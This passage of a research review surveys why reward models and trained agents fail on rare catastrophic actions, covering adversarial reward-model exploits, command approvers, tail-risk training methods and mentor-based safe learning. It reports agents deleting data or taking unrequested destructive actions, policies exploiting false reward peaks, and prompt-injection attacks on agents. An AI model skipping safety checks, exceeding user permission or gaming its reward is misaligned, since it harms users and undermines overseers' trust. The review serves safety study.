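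| Answers from GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Gibberish from the first version of the search | 33.6 |
| Gibberish from the second version | 43.8 |

All 800 responses from the second version outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar, and a test with random sequences would have missed these peaks. The result doesn't contradict the evidence for light tails, because that evidence depends on how often the base model would write such text, and the search had no penalty for diverging from the base model.

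False peaks can also be broad. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) searched for misleading text that raises the scores of *process reward models*, which score each step of a piece of reasoning. One small model's score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, and it rose similarly on a second set of problems. The score stayed high when the text changed slightly, so the model overrated a whole region of inputs. A larger model from the same family rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and a third model's score fell during the search.

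None of these searches could be exhaustive, but a search of very short answers can be. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer. That meant about 128,000 answers for some models and 256,000 for others. (With two tokens, even the smaller vocabulary would give 16 billion answers.)

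The models distinguished more finely between good answers than between bad ones. In one small model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, "pathologist" scored −9.25 and "massacres" scored −9.31. Neither of the last two is a sensible answer to the question, so both low scores were correct. But models probably score actions this way too, because raters' choices reveal little about severity. If so, the scores won't show which bad action is a catastrophe.

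The search also found harmless words with terrible scores, the opposite error from missing a catastrophe. Several were names of identity groups, perhaps because the models had learned to associate those names with hateful text. Models with similar training often ranked the same answers very differently, which suggests that comparing several models might expose their errors.

### When several models make the same mistake

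An *ensemble*, a group of models whose scores developers combine, works well against high scores that arise by chance in a single model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned rewards to train new agents from scratch. In a small artificial environment, the new agents sometimes exploited "reward delusions", high scores for situations missing from the training data. An ensemble of five reward models lowered these scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original agent.

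*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and other reward models disagree about, and collects these as examples of likely errors. This method can't find an error that all the models share.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how often reward models share errors. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random starting points, then trained each copy five times on human judgments. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, two models from different copies disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Combining five models from different copies improved the results. In summarizing online posts, the summaries this combination chose beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for summaries chosen by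 a single reward model.

The reward models in an ensemble still shared false peaks. When the researchers trained chatbots against the ensembles, about half of one chatbot's answers became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length, and summaries from a model trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that differences between the models' scores are useful in borderline cases, but that the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the data.

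Afrin and Shihab give a simple formula for this. Suppose that each of *J* judges has an error made up of a shared part *c* and an individual part *u*, all independent of one another. Then:

variance of the average judge's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

average disagreement = (*J* − 1)/*J* × Var(*u*)

("Average judge" here means the average of the judges' scores.) Adding judges reduces the second term of the first line but not the shared error, which doesn't affect how much the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab proved that the shared error can't be determined from the scores alone, because if true quality were lower by some amount and every judge's error were higher by the same amount, the scores would be the same.

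If five reward models all assign a value of 1 to an action worth −100, the models agree and their average is 1. Five models trained only on values of 1 would do this. An ensemble can warn of an unseen catastrophe only if at least some of its members contain information that suggests it, perhaps from different pretraining data.

Real judges seem to share many errors. Afrin and Shihab found that averaging four reward models reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on about 1,000 items and found that they amounted to roughly 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

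### Dangerous commands with harmless twins

The most direct tests of whether isolated catastrophic actions get missed come from *approvers*, programs that decide whether a coding agent may run a command. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command, which differed only in the code that the command ran. The approver didn't normally see that code.

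Without an approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the five approvers that judged only text, the figure ranged from 62.7% to 94.1%. One of these approvers was the permission system from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the researchers ran with a different underlying model. In a related case, the user asked for a routine database migration, and the permission system allowed a command that also deleted three tables.

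Wu and colleagues then gave one approver different kinds of information:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace to observe its effects. In the migration case, the result showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command.

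The first row shows why safe twins matter, because this approver prevented most of the harm by treating everything as suspect. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found the same problem in a judge that saw only a user's request and an agent's final reply. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of four kinds of hidden fault, but it flagged flawless runs just as often because these faults left the reply unchanged. When the same model checked every step, it caught all faults of these kinds and flagged none of 100 flawless runs.

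Step 5 is therefore true for the text-based approvers, which treated destructive commands much like harmless ones. But they failed because their representation left out the commands' effects. An approver whose representation included the effects could recognize most of the harm, even without training on these particular commands. Deleting somebody's files is a familiar kind of harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge would recognize an unprecedented one. Wu and colleagues also didn't vary severity, and half of their tasks were dangerous, so the danger wasn't rare.

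### Guards on real actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tests the company's classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. A more cautious first stage missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, which would have made it acceptable. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

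Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test with dangerous commands. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and showed each of them one such command for approval. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. This is good evidence that a model can recognize many catastrophes from their descriptions, and that people who approve commands all day are a poor safeguard. But the danger of these commands was plain from their text, and the classifier still missed 11%.

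Anthropic also graded real sessions by severity, with 7 out of 10 meaning harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 2.4% of those using the classifier contained unrequested harm at that level or above, compared with 6.3% of those in which people approved each command. These figures don't show what share of all severe actions the classifier catches (its recall), because they don't include the number it blocked.

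An agent can also cause a catastrophe by skipping a safety step, such as making a backup before a risky change. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) tested whether models notice when an agent has skipped a necessary safety step. Claude Opus 4.8, the best existing model tested, found 49% of the skipped steps.

### What no study has measured

Rahman and colleagues come closest to studying rare, irreversible actions in practice. They found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs by agents doing programming, computer and science tasks. About three quarters of these actions were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. A scan for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

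The researchers also tested six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, as judges of these agents' work. Even the best identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. But the first mistake is often just a poor plan, and the published results don't show how many of the irreversible actions the judges would have caught. Newer models may also do better.

No study here isolates the question in step 5. To do so, researchers would have to train a reward model on data that leaves out one kind of severe harm, then compare its scores for actions that cause that harm with its scores for matched harmless actions. The guardrail experiment that withheld whole topics from training did something similar, but it didn't test severity. The approver tests withheld information about an action's effects, rather than a kind of harm from the training data.

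Such a study would also need many severe cases. By the rule of three, researchers would have to test a judge on about 300 irreversible actions and find no misses to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them. Rahman and colleagues found about 49 such actions in 2,518 runs, so at that rate researchers would have to collect and check about 15,000 runs.

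## Why training on average reward discounts rare harm

An agent can learn to risk a catastrophe even if it has experienced that catastrophe many times in training and its reward was correct every time. This is because training usually maximizes average reward, and a rare loss barely changes the average.

### When skipping a check pays

Say the agent has to delete some old database tables. Usually nothing depends on them, but with probability *p* something does, and deleting them then causes a loss of *L*. The agent can check first. This removes the risk but costs *c* in time and effort, whether or not the check finds anything. Deleting without a check loses *pL* on average, so an agent that maximizes average reward skips the check whenever

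*pL* < *c*

In a worked example in *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), skipping a check carries a 10% chance (*p*) of losing 1.5 (*L*), and making the check reduces reward by 0.3 (*c*). Skipping loses only 0.15 on average, which is less than 0.3, so the agent skips the check. In the table with one bad cell, picking cells at random loses only about 0.0001 on average, so no check that reduces reward by more than this is worth making.

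This is sensible if *L* is accurate and the agent's owner cares only about the average. A firm that does thousands of small jobs can absorb a few bad ones. But good results elsewhere don't make up for an irreparable harm, and in practice *L* is whatever number the developers chose.

### What a limit on average cost allows

Developers of safe reinforcement learning often keep harm out of the reward and give the agent a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The agent must then earn the highest reward it can while keeping its average total cost per episode within a limit. *SteinGate* (2026) points out that such a limit lets an agent offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe episodes.

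*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost budget of 25. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten has an average cost of 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

A proof of safety may guarantee only that the average cost stays within a limit. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees this "with high probability", but individual runs can still exceed the limit.

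Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on navigation tasks in which a simulated robot must avoid hazards. The average safety penalty in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. One algorithm kept its average penalty across all episodes to 19, but its average in the worst tenth was 139.

### Ways to measure the tail

Researchers have several stricter measures of cost:

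- A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode exceeds the budget.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%.
- *Entropic risk* is (1/κ) × ln(average of e^(κ × cost)). The exponential makes large costs count far more than small ones, and a larger κ strengthens this effect.
- An *almost-sure constraint* requires every episode to stay within the budget, with probability one.

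The table compares three policies with a budget of 25 and κ = 0.05. The cautious policy has a cost of 20 in every episode, the risky policy is the example above, and the third has a cost of 2,000 once in 10,000 episodes and zero otherwise.

| | Cautious | Risky | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chance of exceeding the budget | 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 20 | 100 | 2 |
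| Entropic risk | 20 | 55 | 1,816 |
| Always within the budget | yes | no | no |

The average ranks the three policies in the reverse of the order that someone trying to avoid disasters would choose. CVaR detects the risky policy but gives the policy with the rare disaster the best score, because it averages over the worst 10% of episodes and nearly all of those have no loss. Entropic risk detects both, but only if κ is large enough. With κ = 0.001, the third policy's entropic risk is 0.6.

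CVaR could catch the rare disaster if it covered only the worst 0.01% of episodes, but then it would be hard to estimate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the relative variance of such estimates is inversely proportional to the share of episodes they cover. Estimating the worst 0.01% as precisely as the worst 10% therefore takes about 1,000 times as many episodes. Fitting a bell curve to the costs doesn't solve the problem. In one of the paper's tasks, the curve understated the chance of exceeding the limit by a factor of 2 million.

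The paper's own method bounds the chance of exceeding the cost budget using only the average and variance of the costs. In three simulated tasks with a 2% limit on that chance, it exceeded the budget in 0.2% to 1.6% of episodes, less often than any of the four other methods tested. It also earned the least reward of the five in two of the tasks.

Some methods aim to satisfy the almost-sure constraint. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the agent's state, so the agent can act more carefully as the budget runs out. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, argue that a car must keep a safe distance at all times, since a collision takes only one time step. They assign this task to a separate emergency controller. Over *n* steps, the chance of never leaving the safe states shrinks roughly like Λⁿ for some number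 Λ of at most 1. The emergency controller tries to make Λ as large as possible, assuming that the regular controller does the worst it can.

A better measure doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming applied four kinds of stronger constraint, including one modelled on *Saute RL*, to a navigation task with many hazards. The robot stopped earning reward before its worst episodes came within the budget. Several methods succeeded on tasks where a simulated body had to run without breaking a speed limit. Trained agents in those tasks could often finish an episode safely and with a high reward. In one of the navigation tasks, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those earned a high reward. This difference may explain the different results, but the two kinds of task also differ in many other ways.

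### Harmless requests with hidden hazards

Software agents can usually finish a job safely by checking first. Dong and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeTask, to test whether training teaches agents to check. It has 1,295 tasks from 64 areas of business. Every request is harmless, but in 12.4% of episodes on average, a hidden hazard makes the direct approach destructive.

One task asks the agent to retire three old tables of prices at a home goods company. In 10% of episodes, 1,126 of the prices exist nowhere else, and deleting the tables destroys them for good. A single tool call would reveal this. Finishing the job earns 1 point, each tool call costs 0.05, and the check costs a further 0.20. If the agent destroys the prices, its reward is −0.70 whatever else it does. The rewards for the two approaches are then:

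| | No hazard (90%) | Hazard (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.74 |
| Check, and fix any problem before deleting | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Deleting at once has the higher average by design, because Dong and colleagues kept a task only if the direct approach beat the best safe one by 0.03 to 0.30 on average. The benchmark can therefore show what happens when *pL* < *c*, but not how often real training meets that condition. A language model chose the penalty for each task, and −0.70 seems lenient for destroying a company's data. If the reward had been −2 instead, checking would have had the higher average.

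The standard training method in the study was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is widely used for language models. For each request, the model makes a group of attempts, here 32. GRPO gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

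Dong and colleagues' alternative, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), replaces the average with a version of entropic risk. It computes the same standardized score *z* for each attempt, and then

weight = e^(−2*z*) / (sum of e^(−2*z*) over the group)

advantage = 1 − (group size × weight)

An attempt with a very low reward takes almost all of the weight, so the update consists mostly of discouraging that attempt.

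The table shows results for the language model Qwen3-8B on SafeTask and on an adapted version of CAPE-Bench, an existing benchmark. In CAPE-Bench, a hidden fact determines whether the agent is allowed to do what the user asks. Harm is the share of episodes with a hazard that ended in harm, and completion is the share of hazard-free episodes in which the agent finished the job.

| | SafeTask harm | SafeTask completion | CAPE-Bench harm | CAPE-Bench completion |
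|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.6% | 96.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| Told to be careful, no training | 85.5% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 72.3% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| GRPO with a limit on the average harm rate | 99.1% | 99.4% | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% |

Training with GRPO made the agent more useful and more dangerous. Before training, the agent sometimes checked before acting. Attempts that included a check earned less reward on average than direct ones, so training nearly eliminated them. A failure to generalize can't explain the result, because the agent encountered the hazards during training and received a negative reward each time it caused a catastrophe.

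TAP reduced harm without making the agent refuse work. On CAPE-Bench, the agent learned to ask for permission first in almost every episode, but on SafeTask it still caused harm in two thirds of the episodes with a hazard. Results were similar for two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-4B, although OLMo's harm rate on SafeTask fell only from 84.8% to 81.6%. The SafeTask requests to Qwen and Gemma ended with an instruction to use "as few tool calls as possible", which encourages the shortcut.

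The zero on CAPE-Bench comes from 256 episodes with a hazard, built from only four templates. Dong and colleagues kept only templates on which the untrained model took the careful path at least 5% of the time, since training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs. They also raised the hazard rate during CAPE-Bench training from 10% to 40%. To compensate, they weighted each hazardous episode by 0.25 and each safe one by 1.5, as in importance sampling. SafeTask training used each task's own hazard rate. The oversampling may have helped TAP do better on CAPE-Bench than on SafeTask, though the tasks also differ.

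Caution can also lower average reward. In a separate test with annual investment returns since 1927, GRPO learned to pick the stock market, which returned an average of 12.2% a year, while TAP learned to pick one-month Treasury bills, which returned 3.3%. Many people saving for retirement would prefer the stock market, so the right amount of risk aversion depends on whether later gains can make up for a loss.

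### Why a larger penalty barely helped

The obvious remedy is to raise *L* until *pL* exceeds *c*. Dong and colleagues tried multiplying all negative rewards by 4 and by 8. Qwen's harm rate on SafeTask was 91.6% before training, 99.7% under ordinary GRPO, 98.6% with the multiplier of 4, and 94.3% with the multiplier of 8.

Standardization explains most of this. A bigger penalty also increases the group's standard deviation, and GRPO divides by it. Take a group of 32 attempts in which 16 check first and earn 0.7, 15 act directly and earn 1, and one acts directly and causes harm, for a reward of −1. The advantages are:

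| | Harmful attempt | Each attempt that checked | Each direct attempt that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −5.06 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | −5.48 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | −5.54 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GRPO, unlimited penalty | −5.57 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| TAP | −30.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With GRPO, the advantage of a single harmful attempt in a group of 32 can't fall below −√31 (about −5.57), however large the penalty. Direct attempts that succeed also always score at least as well as attempts that check.

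The larger penalty raises the advantage of checking slightly in this group, but it has no effect in a group where no harm occurs. If the learner checks in 16 attempts and acts directly without harm in the other 16, each attempt with a check has an advantage of −1. With a hazard rate of 8%, about 26% of groups with 16 direct attempts contain no harm. Averaged over all groups with this split, whether or not harm occurs, the advantage of checking is −0.09 even with an unlimited penalty, so training still discourages it. At a hazard rate of 10%, the average is close to zero. Under TAP with the original penalty and a hazard rate of 8%, it is about +0.5.

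The larger penalty therefore fails partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, a large enough penalty would make checking the better choice on average. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this could work but don't include it in their experiments, so we don't know how it would compare with TAP.

They tested TAP's weighting without standardization. As an agent's attempts become more alike during training, the differences between their raw rewards shrink, and the weighting becomes almost even. This version did worse than TAP on all three models, and Gemma's harm rate rose to 99.6%.

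At least one method before TAP also trained language models on their worst results. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that maximizes the average reward of the worst responses, which is CVaR applied to rewards.

### Tail limits while an agent works

Developers can also apply a tail measure to an agent that has already been trained. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give an agent one safety budget for a whole job, so that a risky early step leaves less room for later ones. Before each step, their system does the following:

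1. It samples several possible outcomes of the action that the agent proposes.
2. It gives each outcome a cost, using fixed rules and a language model's judgment.
3. It averages the highest costs, with more weight on the worst.
4. It allows the step if the result fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise it rejects the action and has the agent try another. After about three failed attempts, it stops the job.

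The researchers tested the system on attacks that insert malicious instructions into an agent's input to make it misbehave. With GPT-5.2 as the agent's model, attacks placed directly in the user's prompt succeeded 69.8% of the time without a defence and 48.4% with the full system. When the researchers replaced the tail measure with an average, the success rate rose to 77.8%, worse than with no defence. Using an average also made the system less safe with the other three models in that comparison.

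This supports using a tail measure, but almost half of the attacks still succeeded. The tests also involved deliberate attacks, whereas the hazards in SafeTask are accidents. And the system depends on its cost estimates. If neither the rules nor the language model flags a command as destructive, even the worst sampled outcome has a low cost.

### Dangers that an agent forgets

Older work on video games found another way for correct negative rewards to lose their effect. As an agent learns to avoid a danger, the danger disappears from its recent experience, and further training can overwrite what it learned.

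*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a simple game. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the edge. A neural network quickly learned to stay back from the edge, then drifted into always moving uphill, and kept dying periodically throughout training. A large penalty doesn't solve this, because the network stops learning from a death once it drops out of the network's stored experience.

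They added a second network that predicted whether a catastrophe was near, and subtracted its prediction from the agent's reward. Half of this network's training examples always came from a permanent store of dangerous situations, so it couldn't forget them. On the hill, the agents stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing the original network more of its past catastrophes hadn't helped. The warning also had to come early enough for the agent to recover. In a pole-balancing game, the method failed in runs where the second network raised its prediction only five moves before the pole fell.

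In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent catastrophes from the start. A person watched an agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have led to one. The researchers then trained a network to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. In Pong and Space Invaders, where they had chosen simple catastrophes, the agents never caused one. In Road Runner, the rate of catastrophes fell by a factor of 50 but not to zero. An early version of the blocker failed there because the agent found a corner of the screen where dying raised its score and the blocker didn't recognize the danger.

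For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but whose actions were not blocked. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its most likely action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions, which suggests that forgetting was the cause.

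The networks in both studies were tiny by current standards, so the rates of forgetting don't apply to today's models. The time it takes to find examples of catastrophes is a more lasting problem. The Pong blocker needed about 120 of them. A new agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation, a person needed about four hours to collect enough. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days.

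### Outcomes that nobody sampled or modelled

Each of these methods changes how much an outcome counts, so the outcome has to occur during training. TAP can give almost all of a group's weight to one harmful attempt, but only if the group contains one. About 93% of groups of 32 episodes include at least one with a hazard when the hazard rate is 8%.

Dong and colleagues trained on SafeTask with 640 groups, or 20,480 attempts. A hazard that occurred once in 10,000 attempts would appear about twice during that training. In the other 638 or so groups, checking would only reduce reward, and TAP would discourage it just as GRPO does. If the hazard occurred once in a million attempts, there would be a 98% chance that it never appeared in training. Increasing the hazard rate artificially, as in the CAPE-Bench training, works only for hazards somebody has already thought of.

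The other measures have the same limit. If the loss is zero in every sampled episode, then the CVaR, entropic risk and variance of the sample are all zero. A model of the world can supply outcomes that are missing from the sample. Saunders and colleagues compare this to chemists, who know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. But the model has to predict the harm, because a risk measure can't account for harm that the model leaves out.

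In the table with one bad cell, the values the learner has seen or predicted are usually all 1, so any weighted average of them is also 1. An agent would be wary of action 90 only if lacking judgments of an action made it pessimistic about that action, and none of these objectives trains it to be pessimistic for that reason.

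## Acting safely without knowing where the catastrophe is

The last step of the original argument assumes that the agent trusts its estimates even where it has no evidence for them. An agent that distrusted such estimates could avoid action 90 without knowing what is wrong with it.

Distrust isn't always enough to keep an agent safe. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent has as much reason to distrust the wonderful action as the ruinous one. To do better than guessing, it needs an action it already knows is safe, someone to ask, or an assumption that connects these two actions to others.

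The table with one bad cell is easier, because it does contain actions known to be safe. Of the thousand actions in situation 412, people have judged about 50, and if the bad cell isn't among them, all 50 are worth 1. An agent that takes only actions people have judged good in the same situation will never take action 90, even though the learner's estimate for that action is still wrong. Step 5 of the argument is then true, but step 6 is false. The agent loses nothing by following this rule here, since no cell is worth more than 1, but if one of the unjudged actions were worth 5, the rule would keep the agent from discovering it.

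*Offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records without testing anything itself, often uses a softer version of this rule. The agent subtracts a penalty from each estimate, larger where there is less evidence, and picks the action with the highest result. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for a judged action and 2 for an unjudged one. Action 90, with its estimate of 1.01, then scores −0.99, below the judged actions' 0.9. But an unjudged action with an estimate of 5 would score 3 and still be picked, so the penalty has to be larger than the learner's largest overestimates.

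Both rules work in the table because situation 412 keeps coming back. A real agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to decide which earlier situations are similar enough to rely on.

### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor. At each step the agent sees a description *x* of its situation and either acts or asks, in which case the mentor shows what they would do. The payoff μ(*x*, *y*) is the chance that action *y* avoids a catastrophe in situation *x*. The agent never sees payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Multiplying the payoffs of all the steps gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and the agent's regret is

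regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to approach zero as runs get longer. Low regret is reassuring only if the mentor is safe, because an agent that copies a reckless mentor has zero regret.

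The agent also needs some reason to believe that an answer in one situation applies in another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption *local generalization*:

|μ(*x*, mentor's action at *x*) − μ(*x*, mentor's action at *x*′)| ≤ L × (distance from *x* to *x*′)

Both payoffs are for the current situation *x*, and the second is for copying what the mentor did in the other situation, *x*′. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.01, copying adds at most one percentage point to the risk. The condition doesn't limit how bad an action can be if the mentor never takes it in nearby situations, but it does rule out isolated catastrophes caused by taking the mentor's usual action in a situation that looks usual.

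Even with this assumption, an agent that asks too rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

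This works because the mentor's behaviour is as irregular as 10,000 coin flips. If the mentor's policy instead belongs to a class simple enough for ordinary online learning, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can succeed. Their algorithm does the following:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following. From time to time it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the policies that got the answer wrong.
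2. At each step, it picks a policy according to the weights and sees which action that policy proposes.
3. It checks whether the mentor has taken this same action in a similar situation. If so, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the check in the third step limits how much harm each mistake can do. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need to know the class of policies. It therefore also relies on a simplicity assumption, though about the mentor's behaviour rather than about values.

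### When actions change what happens next

In that model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. A 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues covers agents that must also earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently change which states are reachable. It defines regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the agent's total reward. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent in Hell therefore accumulates regret for every step that the mentor would have spent in Heaven. Some earlier definitions compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so they assign it no regret in Hell, where all actions are equally bad.

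Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm with a small enough total risk earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If *R* bounds the agent's excess risk, added up over *T* steps, the agent's reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (*T* + 1) × *R*. Roughly, this is because the agent has only a small chance of ending up somewhere worse, and the most it can lose there is the whole run's reward. So if *R* approaches zero, the average loss per step does too. They know of no earlier such guarantee for an agent with infinitely many possible states and no resets.

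The guarantee weakens quickly as descriptions get longer. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps spent asking shrinks like *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Numbers in the description | Share of a million steps spent asking | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

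The excess risk shrinks at about the same rate. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent currently has to cover the whole space of situations by asking.

### Abstaining when there is no one to ask

Providing a mentor for every deployed system may be impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to do well in one familiar situation, the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. An input's distance from the origin therefore measures how unfamiliar it is.

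One of two impossibility results concerns agents that aren't cautious. If the average distance of inputs is infinite, an agent that always commits on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms risk this loss because they begin by trying every action once.

The other result shows that caution can't always help. Suppose a run has a million steps, L is 1, and every input is a million units from the origin. The policy might earn 1 on every step, or it might lose almost a million each time. The agent learns nothing about which is true by abstaining. If it never commits, it may miss out on a million points, but committing even once to find out may lose about as much. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a small average loss per step.

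When most inputs are closer, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does better:

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln *T*, which is about 14 for a million steps, and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into small boxes and keeps an average of the rewards in each.
3. It commits in every box until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful.

For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average loss per step compared with perfect play approaches zero. The bound on the total loss grows like *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1), plus a term for inputs outside the region. With one number per input and a million steps, the first part is 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that abstained every time could miss at most a million points, so the bound becomes useful only in longer runs. With ten numbers per input, the region would contain about 65 quadrillion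 boxes, and the agent would learn about each one separately.

The third step makes this algorithm less cautious than it sounds. Inside the trusted region, the agent learns that a box is harmful by committing there and taking the loss. The region only limits that loss to roughly L times the radius. With L = 1, the limit is about 14 points, which hardly matters over a million steps. With the L of 1,010 used earlier for a narrow pit, it is about 14,000, and an action worth −100 could lie almost anywhere in the region. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model any loss becomes tolerable if the run is long enough. So the algorithm can't guarantee that the agent will avoid a harm that must never happen.

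Abstaining also isn't always safe. A self-driving car can't safely stop making decisions in the middle of a motorway, and an agent that abandons a database migration halfway may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

### The lava that nobody mentioned

The agent can also be unsure about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is programming a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass and tests it on a map with only those two terrains. The robot later encounters lava. The reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into the lava.

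The method treats the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about the one she wanted. Let *w* be a possible list of weights, one for each kind of terrain, and let φ list how much of each terrain the robot crosses on the test map when it follows Alice's function. Then

P(*w* | what Alice wrote) ∝ P(*w*) × e^(β *w*·φ) / *Z*(*w*)

where β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions and *Z*(*w*) adjusts for how well other functions would have done on that map. The map has no lava, so the entry for lava in φ is zero and the weight on lava has no effect on the result. Alice's function is therefore no evidence about lava at all, and every weight remains as likely as it was before.

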